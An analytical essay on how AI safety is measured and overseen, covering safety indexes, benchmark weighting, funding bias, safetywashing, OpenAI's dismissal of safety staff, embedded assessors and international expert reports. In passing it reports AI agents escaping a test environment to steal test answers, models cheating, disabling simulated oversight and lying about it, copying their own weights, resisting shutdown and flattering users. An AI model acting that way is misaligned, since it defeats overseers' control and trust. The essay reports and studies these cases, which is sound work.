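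The index mostly rewards what companies write down and disclose. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and the institute advises DeepSeek and Mistral to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers a company tests for and what it will do about them. A company could follow that advice without changing its models. The institute would answer that outsiders can't hold a company to rules it has never published. That is a good argument for disclosure, but disclosure still doesn't measure harm. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

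This ranking depends on values as openly as CAISI's test of narratives did. The reviewers treated the industry's move into military work as an emerging harm and criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". A Pentagon official might count the same contracts in the company's favour. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers also said that the four highest-ranked companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause development. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The imagined government that accepted twice the risk reasoned the same way, because it expected a rival to gain from its delay. Whether this reasoning deserves a lower grade depends partly on values.

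The panel includes Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Sneha Revanur, who have all campaigned for stricter control of AI, and Yi Zeng, who directs a safety institute in Beijing. Each reviewer could decide how much weight to give the evidence, and the individual grades are secret. Anthropic's C+ could be the average of seven similar grades or of B's and D's. The geneticists who hid their differences over radiation knew how far apart they were, but readers of the index can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

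The institute is devoted to preventing catastrophe, so it may choose indicators about catastrophe. That is a more plausible worry than donors influencing the grades. The institute's largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Elon Musk was an early donor, but his company xAI got an F.

### When the weights decide the order

In a hypothetical example, testers score two systems, A and B, from 0 to 100 on how reliably each refuses dangerous requests and how reliably each works without cheating.

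| | Refusing | Not cheating | Average, equal weights | Average, 70% on refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 75.0 | 81.0 |
| B | 70 | 85 | 77.5 | 74.5 |

B ranks first if the two properties count equally, and A ranks first if refusing counts for 70 percent. The order switches when refusing counts for 25/45 of the total, or about 56 percent. A police force worried about terrorists and an accountancy firm worried about false records could accept all four scores and still recommend different systems. If a regulator instead requires at least 65 on each property, A fails regardless of its average.

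Evidence can settle the four scores, and this can narrow the dispute about weights. Suppose a better test lowers A's score for refusing from 90 to 75. A then ranks above B only if refusing gets more than 83 percent of the weight, which few people would give it. If the score falls below 70, B is better on both properties and ranks first whatever the weights.

Evidence can also inform the weights. Researchers could find out how often each kind of failure happens, whom it hurts and how badly. If cheating turned out to waste a few hours of firms' time while failures to refuse led to deaths, most people would put more weight on refusing. But no experiment can determine how many ruined businesses are as bad as one death, or whether harm to strangers matters more than harm to a customer who accepted the risk.

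The choice of scale affects a ranking much as a weight does. GPT-6.2 Astra worked without cheating in 99.2 percent of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 95.9 percent, which looks like a near tie. Their cheating rates were 0.8 and 4.1 percent, which looks like a fivefold difference. If the non-cheating rates were averaged with another score, the gap would hardly affect the result, but a ranking based on the ratio of cheating rates would make it decisive.

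Some published results depend much less than others on how the criteria are weighted. CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight. In a plain average of its percentages, V4 narrowly beats Opus 4.6 in mathematics and natural science (89.2 to 87.6) but loses in the other three areas (45.7 to 59.5). V4 would lead overall only if mathematics and natural science together had about 90 percent of the weight, instead of the 40 percent CAISI gave them. Even a critic who dislikes the centre's mandate would have trouble reversing the result by changing the weights.

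Meta's lead over Z.ai in the AI Safety Index is less secure, because Z.ai got the better grade for current harms. Z.ai would move ahead if current harms counted for more than about 44 percent of the total and the other five areas were weighted equally, according to a rough calculation from the letter grades. Current harms would count for 17 percent if all six areas were weighted equally. Many AI ethics researchers might think 44 percent is reasonable.

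A system that does better on every criterion ranks higher however the criteria are weighted. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than Gemini 4 Neon on cheating and on safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, so no weighting of those three results can put Neon ahead of Astra. Adding the results on hijacking, where Google's newest models did well, might allow weightings that put Neon ahead.

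## Company money and the choice of what safety research studies

The choice of safety tests can depend on who pays for them. AI companies employ many safety researchers and decide which outsiders may examine their unreleased models. A company might press researchers to hide bad news, but money can also distort a field's findings when nobody hides anything.

### How a funder can bias honest research

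The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner call this process industrial selection. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2022), they use a formal model and the history of medicine to argue that company funding can bias a scientific community without corrupting anyone in it. Funding can have this effect if researchers use different methods and the system rewards success.

Suppose 100 research groups test AI systems for some hazard. Half use method A, which flags the hazard in 30 percent of studies, and half use method B, which flags it in 10 percent. Each group does one study per round, and the company that pays them renews only the groups that flagged nothing. On average, this happens:

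| Rounds completed | Groups using A | Groups using B | B's share | Average rate of flagged hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 35 | 45 | 56% | 19% |
| 2 | 24.5 | 40.5 | 62% | 18% |
| 3 | 17.2 | 36.5 | 68% | 16% |

After ten rounds, B's share would be 93 percent and the average rate 11.5 percent. A survey of the surviving groups would show growing agreement that the hazard is rare, even though every group had reported exactly what it found and the AI systems hadn't changed.

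The example does not specify which method is right. If A mostly raises false alarms, the company has weeded out a bad method, and it may sincerely believe that it is doing so. But its rule favours B whether or not A's alarms are mostly false, so B's popularity is not evidence that B works.

Holman and Bruner draw on the history of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Heart-attack patients who have many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so some cardiologists judged a drug by whether it suppressed the extra beats. Others doubted that this was enough. Drug companies had good reason to fund the first group, whose method made their products look effective. In 1989 a large trial reported that 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo, even though the drugs suppressed the extra beats.

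Holman and Bruner argue that independent funding, though the natural remedy, can make the problem worse unless it comes with further restrictions. In the example, suppose a public agency offers 50 new grants after the third round and favours groups with a good track record. If it follows the surviving groups' proportions, 34 of the grants go to method B, so public funding has the same bias. If it gives 25 grants to each method regardless of record, B's share falls from 68 to 59 percent.

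### The evidence from drug trials

Medicine has the best measurements of how sponsorship affects results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that were not. Andreas Lundh and colleagues wrote the review for Cochrane, an international network that pools medical studies.

| What favoured the product | Sponsored studies compared with others | 95% confidence interval |
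|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness | 1.27 times as often | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The figure for harms is the closest comparison for AI safety but also the least certain. Its confidence interval is so wide that sponsored studies might report harm more often than independent ones.

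Careless work doesn't seem to explain the difference. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the usual checks of quality, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. The bias may come from choices made before a trial starts, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of its rival. That pattern would fit industrial selection, but it would also fit a company deliberately designing easy tests or withholding unfavourable results. Companies may also pay for trials mainly when they already have good reason to expect success.

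### What AI companies publish

The closest evidence for AI is about the topics companies study, not the conclusions they reach. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. Strauss and colleagues used a language model to help identify 1,178 of these papers as research on safety or reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight risky subjects, such as medicine and misinformation, and found them in 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers.

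They conclude that companies concentrate on training and testing before a product's release and "severely neglect" what happens after it. The neglect looks real, but a gap of two percentage points is weak evidence that it is particular to companies. Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety overall, 16 percent compared with 12 percent.

Dividing the published counts by each side's total output gives a more detailed picture:

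| Subject | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Auditing and disclosure | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies publish twice as often as universities on invented facts and coding errors, which fits a commercial motive because these problems annoy paying customers. But the gaps on addiction and copyright are close to zero because hardly anyone publishes on these subjects, and none of the papers dealt with people who become addicted to a chatbot or form a relationship with one. If companies were avoiding subjects that might get them sued, one would expect the widest gaps on addiction and copyright, because people have already sued AI developers over both.

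The gap in medicine may have little to do with safety. Only 26 percent of the papers with medical keywords were safety papers, and the rest could include papers on software that summarises hospital notes. Universities with medical schools will naturally publish more of those.

Universities may neglect the same subjects as companies because university researchers lack the data. A company can see what users ask its chatbot and what goes wrong, while outsiders depend on press reports and a few released collections of conversations. Strauss and colleagues argue that a company has little reason to share records that might support a lawsuit against it. If they are right, company control of the data could also explain why universities publish so little on these subjects, and comparing university papers with company papers would understate the effect of that control. They propose giving approved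 academics samples of the records and accredited auditors more, with some legal protection for companies that share them.

All these figures count publications, so they can't distinguish a company that studies addiction and keeps the results private from one that never studied it. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly for competitive reasons. Strauss and colleagues also blame the companies' priorities partly on an "x-risk" ideology, meaning a preoccupation with existential risk. Their counts can't separate the effect of this belief from that of money, because a researcher who joins a company out of fear of extinction will write about alignment without anyone telling her to.

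The companies' choices about what to study also affect outside researchers, who build on the companies' work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

### Safety scores that mostly measure ability

The extra heartbeats were a stand-in for whether patients lived, which was what doctors cared about. Safety benchmarks are also stand-ins, and in *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether such benchmarks measure safety or just how capable a model is.

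Ren and colleagues gave 26 chat models twelve tests of general ability, such as school mathematics and medical exams, and put the results on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to combine each model's twelve results into a weighted sum, with the weights chosen to make the sums differ as much as possible between models. This sum was the model's capability score, and it accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the results. The researchers ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking.

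The measure they used, Spearman's correlation, is 100 percent if the rankings are identical and −100 percent if one reverses the other. For five models, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / 120.

If the top two models swap places in the safety ranking, and so do the bottom two, four models each move one place and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80 percent.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
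|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people have written | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

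Since the capability score accounts for about 71 percent of the variation in the twelve ability tests, its correlation with a typical test should be roughly 84 percent. So TruthfulQA, supposedly a safety benchmark, tracked general ability almost as closely as the ability tests did. Ren and colleagues concluded that this was true of around half of the safety benchmarks. A company could train a larger model, see its score on such a benchmark rise and announce progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing. They say Google DeepMind reported one part of a bias benchmark as a safety result, although the benchmark's designers had included that part only for comparison.

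Even the choice of formula can affect how closely a calibration score tracks accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 percent of the time when it says it is 70 percent sure. Many researchers measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Suppose one model is right 60 percent of the time and always says 60 percent, while another is right 90 percent of the time and always says 80. The first is perfectly calibrated, but the second has the better Brier score (0.10 against 0.24) because the score also rewards accuracy. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration alone had 20.1 percent.

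A safety gain that correlates highly with capability is still real. If a more capable model repeats fewer medical myths, its users are safer in that respect. Ren and colleagues accept this, but they want safety researchers to work on problems that won't go away as models improve. Their negative correlations are more worrying, because the more capable models flattered users more and answered more questions about weapons correctly. A company can present a new model as safer than its predecessor by publishing only its TruthfulQA score, while a critic can present the same model as more dangerous by publishing only its WMDP score.

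The figure of "around half" depends on which tests one counts. Ren and colleagues included GPQA and QuALITY, two exams that researchers use in experiments on supervising AI, and models' scores on both closely followed their ability. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, which helped to create WMDP, so they had some interest in WMDP doing well. But the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had also led the work on ETHICS, which did badly.

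Ren and several colleagues followed up in 2025 with MASK, a benchmark designed to separate honesty from accuracy. It records a model's answer without any pressure to lie, then pressures the model to answer differently and checks whether the two answers conflict. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. The models in the 2024 study are weak by today's standards, so the individual correlations may have changed since.

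### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Companies also decide who works on safety. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI asked METR, the non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

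OpenAI said the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct but didn't disclose the specific violations. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers gave their side in a joint letter on 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that he was fired over how he communicated with METR, and he responded that talking to METR was his job. Wang said she was told she was fired for opening an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it never did. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping it possible to monitor AI systems, and according to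 the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. The three also denied leaking concerns to the press about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have reasons it can't publish, and people who lose their jobs seldom give a neutral account of why. The two accounts could also both be true, because a company can punish a real breach that it would have overlooked in a less troublesome employee. To find out whether that happened, outsiders would have to know how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rules.

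Industrial selection could operate here even if OpenAI is telling the truth. An employee who sends outsiders 100 documents a year has ten times as many chances to break a confidentiality rule as one who sends ten. So a company that enforces the rule fairly will tend to lose the people who work most closely with outside evaluators.

The dismissals followed a reorganisation. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI broke up its preparedness team in August, the third safety group it has disbanded. Breaking up a team doesn't necessarily end its work, but outsiders then have more trouble seeing who is responsible for it.

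### What outside evaluators may see

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict what outside auditors could see. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that later that month the company named four areas for outside assessors and seven principles for their work, including time to fix problems before publication.

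In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four organisations that would work inside it:

| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and how well its monitors work |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour |
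| Goodfire | What goes on inside models during training |

OpenAI didn't drop METR, which counts against the researchers' worst fear. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise.

The assessors have less access than an employee does. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can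 ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The assessments are also short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work by a team of six, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

The publication rules are better than one might expect. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for cuts just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. The rules are weaker for conversations with employees. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend, and no record shows it. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Otherwise, Apollo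 can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits its conclusions. An engineer who saw OpenAI dismiss Korbak may not come forward at all, whether or not the dismissal was justified.

OpenAI chose these assessors and will presumably decide whether to invite them back, so industrial selection could begin at renewal. If the assessors with the harshest reports get a second contract, the worry will look exaggerated. METR's return after its report on the break-in is an encouraging early sign. A regulator could remove much of the worry by choosing the assessors itself or picking qualified ones at random.

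### Whether companies exaggerate the danger

Many people suspect AI companies of the opposite fault, exaggerating the danger for profit. Alexander describes three versions of this suspicion. In the first, companies say their product could kill everyone so that customers will think it powerful enough to run an office. In the second, they talk about extinction to distract newspapers from present harms such as plagiarism. In the third, they hope governments will decide AI is too dangerous for ordinary firms and license only a few large ones.

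The most prominent warning of 2026 came from inside the industry. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, has 1,171 signatories from leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. It warns that AI that automates AI research might advance faster than people can understand or control. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that work.

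In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), one outside observer said there was "strong consensus" on the point, but the signatories agree on less than that suggests. They want the option of slowing down later, and another observer who had talked to many of them said they didn't want a pause. The list also leaves out how many employees declined to sign, so it isn't evidence of what most people in the industry think.

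The theory about licences fits this statement poorly, because the statement doesn't ask for licences and employees of rival companies signed it together. Companies also had recent evidence that alarm can cost them money. In the two months before the statement, according to Nolan, US officials had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of another. Still, a slowdown that applies to every company would help whichever ones are ahead when it starts, so self-interest could still be a motive.

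The Chinese government rejected a slowdown in September, calling it "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", as TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports. It was responding to newer appeals, chiefly an essay by Amodei, rather than to the July statement. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world, so Beijing had some reason to doubt his neutrality. President Trump also rejected a slowdown because he thought it would let China catch up. Each government assumed that a slowdown would benefit the other side, and neither objection shows whether the danger is real.

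Alexander considers all three stories clearly false. He cites the 2024 AI Impacts survey, in which over half of the mostly academic respondents gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10 percent chance. That is good evidence that the worry exists outside companies. It doesn't show that outsiders are "just as concerned", which would require separate figures for company employees and outsiders. Suppose a quarter of the respondents worked for companies and all of them gave at least 10 percent. The overall share would then reach one half if only a third of the academics did the same.

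Alexander's best-known examples are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Alexander says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company when they raised the alarm, but Hinton had worked at Google until he resigned in 2023. Resigning to speak freely is a good sign that he is sincere, but a former insider isn't an independent check on insiders. LeCun isn't worried, and Alexander notes that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company. But anyone who discounts LeCun's reassurance for that reason should also discount Amodei's warnings.

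Alexander also lists people who left AI companies and then warned about them. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which is hard to explain as marketing. But the list is a biased sample of opinion, because people who leave without issuing a warning don't make the news.

His argument from history is stronger. In 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology, Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In 2017 an adviser Amodei had hired at OpenAI told executives how the company might avert a "catastrophic" arms race. The adviser recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. If that recollection is accurate, at least one executive did not think talk of catastrophe was good for business.

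This makes a deliberate plot unlikely, but industrial selection can happen without one. Investors who want powerful AI have no reason to fund a founder who thinks it should never be built or will never amount to much. They can fund someone who sincerely believes that AI will be enormously powerful and dangerous, and that his own company should build it because he will be more careful than the others. After a few rounds of investment, such people might run most of the leading companies, and their agreement would partly reflect whom investors were willing to fund.

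## The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations panel

A government that trusts neither the warnings nor the reassurances of AI companies can consult experts of its own choosing. Governments have done this jointly twice since 2023. The International AI Safety Report came out of Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Both groups of experts summarise research for governments that compete with one another over AI, and neither may tell those governments what to do.

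### Who controls the wording

Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the Safety Report. The rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) give the chair a lot of power. He picks the writers and senior advisers, and makes the final decisions on the report's scope, content and wording. Each participating country nominates one person to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. If the nominees can't agree, the chair decides, and those who still object can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix.

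Governments can therefore nominate someone who will criticise the report, but they can't delete any of its text. Some nominees were civil servants and others were academics. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, described himself as a conduit to his country's AI experts.

Britain wrote these rules for the first report, which came out as an interim version in May 2024 and in full in January 2025. Short updates followed, such as the one by Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2025). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, came out in February 2026 and followed much the same procedure. According to its contributors list, the nominees gave "technical feedback only".

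Britain still has more influence than the other countries. Its AI Security Institute provides much of the secretariat, which under the original rules advises the chair on whom to appoint and compiles the nominees' comments. This arrangement will last until the countries find a long-term international home for the project, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Nothing suggests that British officials have distorted the findings, but a country that distrusted Britain would have some reason to ask whether they had.

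Bengio recruited people who disagree with him. The senior advisers for 2026 include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who fear that AI could cause extinction, but also Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks governments should ignore extinction forecasts. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor helped write the report. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many civil-society groups reviewed a draft. An asterisk in the reference list marks work that comes mainly from AI companies, so readers who worry about industry influence on research can discount it.

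The report's rules forbid policy recommendations but give no reason. Jeffrey's division of labour provides a good one, since a recommendation depends on how much one values the benefits and fears the losses, and 29 governments won't agree on that. But choosing which subjects to cover also involves values. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and his team dropped these in 2026 to focus on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. Many AI ethics researchers would have chosen differently.

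### What the 2026 edition calls agreed, disputed and unknown

In the chapters on loss of control and on jobs, Bengio and colleagues separate what the evidence shows from what experts dispute and what nobody knows. "Loss of control" means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

| | Loss of control | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Stated as established | Current systems can't cause it, but the relevant abilities are improving | Studies in the US and Denmark find no effect on total employment; several others find fewer jobs for young workers in exposed occupations |
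| Disputed | Whether it is plausible at all, and which abilities it would take | Whether wages and employment will change modestly or fall sharply |
| Unknown | Whether the behaviour seen in laboratories will grow into a serious danger | Which new jobs AI is creating, and how well retraining works |

The chapter on loss of control qualifies the first row. In laboratories, models have switched off simulated oversight and then lied about it, and one copied what it took to be its own weights to a new server. But the models usually failed in basic ways or were caught, and a real loss of control would require several such abilities to work together for a long time.

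The chapter is less informative about the dispute. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, and others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the outcome could be as bad as extinction. The chapter gives no probability and doesn't indicate how many experts hold each view, so a minister can't tell whether the field is split evenly or nine to one. The AI Impacts survey, despite its faults, does provide a distribution of expert opinion.

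Bengio and his team are better at explaining why experts disagree. They trace the dispute over jobs largely to whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people can, and whether new kinds of work will appear. They trace the dispute over loss of control to different assumptions about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them. The Forecasting Research Institute's debate suggests that assumptions about behaviour and use matter more than those about capability, at least over a long period, because its two camps hardly differed on how capable AI would be by 2100.

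On biological weapons, the 2026 edition does not settle the question about model M that the two imagined biologists disagreed on. AI systems can supply expert-level laboratory instructions, and in 2025 several companies added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that a new model would help novices. According to the report, it is hard to assess how much the difficulty of getting and handling materials still holds an attacker back.

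The first row of the table goes out of date fastest. The report uses evidence published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By the end of May 2026, METR had reported that this had risen to just over three hours, and in July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in was not a loss of control in the strict sense, but a government relying on the report's sentence about current systems would have wanted an update by the summer.

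### Which governments took part

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) listed nominees from 30 countries, the European Union and the UN. The American nominee worked at the Department of Commerce. The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also listed nominees from 30 countries, and from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The 2026 edition listed nominees from 29 countries, the same ones as in 2024 except for the United States.

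The US government doesn't seem to have given a public reason for its absence. The absence weakens the claim to international backing, because most of the leading AI companies are American. But it is little evidence against the science, since several of the writers and advisers work at American universities.

"Backing" also overstates what the other 29 did. They each nominated an adviser, and the report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, or even those of the chair. China's participation shows that Beijing thought the exercise worth joining, but not that it accepts the chapter on loss of control.

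### How the United Nations chose its panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. António Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies reviewed the applications. He proposed the list, and the General Assembly had to approve it.

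Such appointments often pass without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States asked for one. The result was 117 in favour and 2 against, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. American allies in Europe and Asia voted yes, as did Russia and China, Newsday reported. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote.

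The American delegate appealed to national sovereignty and called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and shouldn't try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel can't regulate technology and isn't allowed to recommend policies, so her description of it is inaccurate. It is fairer as a description of the regulation that the panel's work might lead to.

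Ukraine abstained for a different reason. It supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links with Russian institutions and helped to run a state-owned bank.

Governments argued about the panel's independence while they were designing it. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel runs and more say in who sits on it, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, yet four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Governments couldn't agree on the panel's working rules, so the founding resolution left them undefined.

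Britain asked the panel's new members to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish what they decided. A week after the panel's first report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complained that it was still unclear how the panel understood its independence or how anyone could check it.

### The panel's first report and a deadline

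The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after its members took office. It covers far more than the Safety Report, including children's rights, minority languages and the spread of computing power. The members warn that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that systems in laboratories have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The executive summary doesn't mention that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is, although the panel's mandate is to record disagreement as well as consensus.

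The panel's treatment of jobs is weaker than the Safety Report's. The panel cites a relative fall of roughly 15 percent in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect. It takes this contrast as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. But the Safety Report cites national studies from both countries that found no effect on overall employment. The contrast may therefore come partly from which workers the researchers counted, and only partly from differences between the two countries.

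The members also sometimes make policy recommendations, despite promising not to. They write that the arrival of AI agents "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems.

Where the two reports agree, their findings aren't independent, because some of the same people worked on both. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. At least three other members of the panel, Balaraman Ravindran, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also advised on the 2026 Safety Report.

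On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a common framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted a shared understanding of emerging risks, credible tests of powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

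He wants work on the shared understanding and the framework to happen at the same time. The UN panel's next annual report is due for a meeting in May 2027, so negotiators who keep to his deadline will have about six months to use it. The American objection also looks more plausible after this speech, because a framework with oversight is closer to regulation than a literature review is.

### What line-by-line approval buys

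People often compare the UN panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), established in 1988. Scientists write the IPCC's long reports, but governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) describes the benefits and drawbacks of this arrangement.

| | IPCC | AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
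|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' part | 195 approve the summary | 29 nominated advisers in 2026 | The General Assembly appointed the members |
| Last word on the text | Governments, for the summary | The chair | The panel |
| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | About one year | One year |

A government can't easily dismiss a sentence it has approved. The IPCC's assessments became the scientific basis for the Paris Agreement, and negotiators from oil exporters and island states could base their arguments on the same text. Any government that dislikes the AI Safety Report can truthfully say that it never approved the text.

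When more governments must approve a text, fewer of its sentences pass unchanged. Suppose each government has a 1 percent chance of objecting to any given sentence, independently of the others. With 29 governments, about 75 percent of sentences would pass unchanged (0.99^29). With 195, only about 14 percent would. Governments tend to object in blocs, so the real share would be higher. Sentences that draw objections have to be softened, moved or cut. In Berlin in 2014, governments removed charts from an IPCC summary that grouped countries' emissions by income, though the scientists kept the material in the full report.

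The UN panel's report has a table on who can prevent AI misuse. It rates the developer's ability as "almost none" for models whose weights anyone can download, and as the maximum available but still insufficient for closed models. Chinese companies publish many of the leading downloadable models, and American companies sell most of the leading closed ones. If governments had to agree on the text, China and the United States would each have a reason to want one half of the table changed, and the most likely compromise would be to leave the table out.

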